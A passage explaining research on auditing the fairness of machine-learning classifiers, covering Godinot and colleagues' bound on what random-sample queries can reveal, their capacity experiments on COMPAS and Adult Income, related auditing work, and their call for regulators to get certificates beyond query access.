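Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that no way of choosing inputs beats random sampling for this guarantee if the class can fit any labels. The difference in approval rates can then still lie anywhere in a range of width

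2 − (share of the first group audited) − (share of the second group audited).

If the auditor has queried 10% of each group, the width is 1.8, or 180 of the 200 points between −100 and +100. The width depends on how many applicants the auditor queried in each group, but not on which ones. The answer for one applicant reveals nothing about the answers for others, because the class allows every combination. The width is the same for an auditor who doesn't know the class.

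Godinot and colleagues also tested linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, with 500 combinations of training settings. They measured capacity by how well a class could fit random labels. With 10% of the data audited, the remaining range widened as capacity grew. On the two larger datasets, COMPAS and Adult Income, the settings that predicted new cases best had fairly low capacity and left a range close to zero. A flexible format doesn't make an audit hard if the auditor knows the company limits its capacity in this way.

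The paper also calls a tree's number of nodes its "capacity" when it describes the result of Yadav and colleagues. That result depends on the tree's size, whereas the theorem about random sampling depends on which functions the class contains. Rewriting a model in a more succinct format could therefore shorten the kind of audit Yadav and colleagues describe without affecting an audit by random sampling, provided that the set of possible functions stays the same.

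Later work also ties these limits to capacity. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) uses the VC dimension to set a lower bound on the number of samples an auditor needs when a model may change. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) treats the model class as only one kind of prior knowledge. An auditor may also have expectations about which answers are plausible for the task, for instance from labelled data, but these help only if they are close to the truth.

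Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than query access. They also suggest requiring companies to generate certificates, which are proofs about their own models. A regulator can check a certificate with little computation, even if generating it takes a lot.
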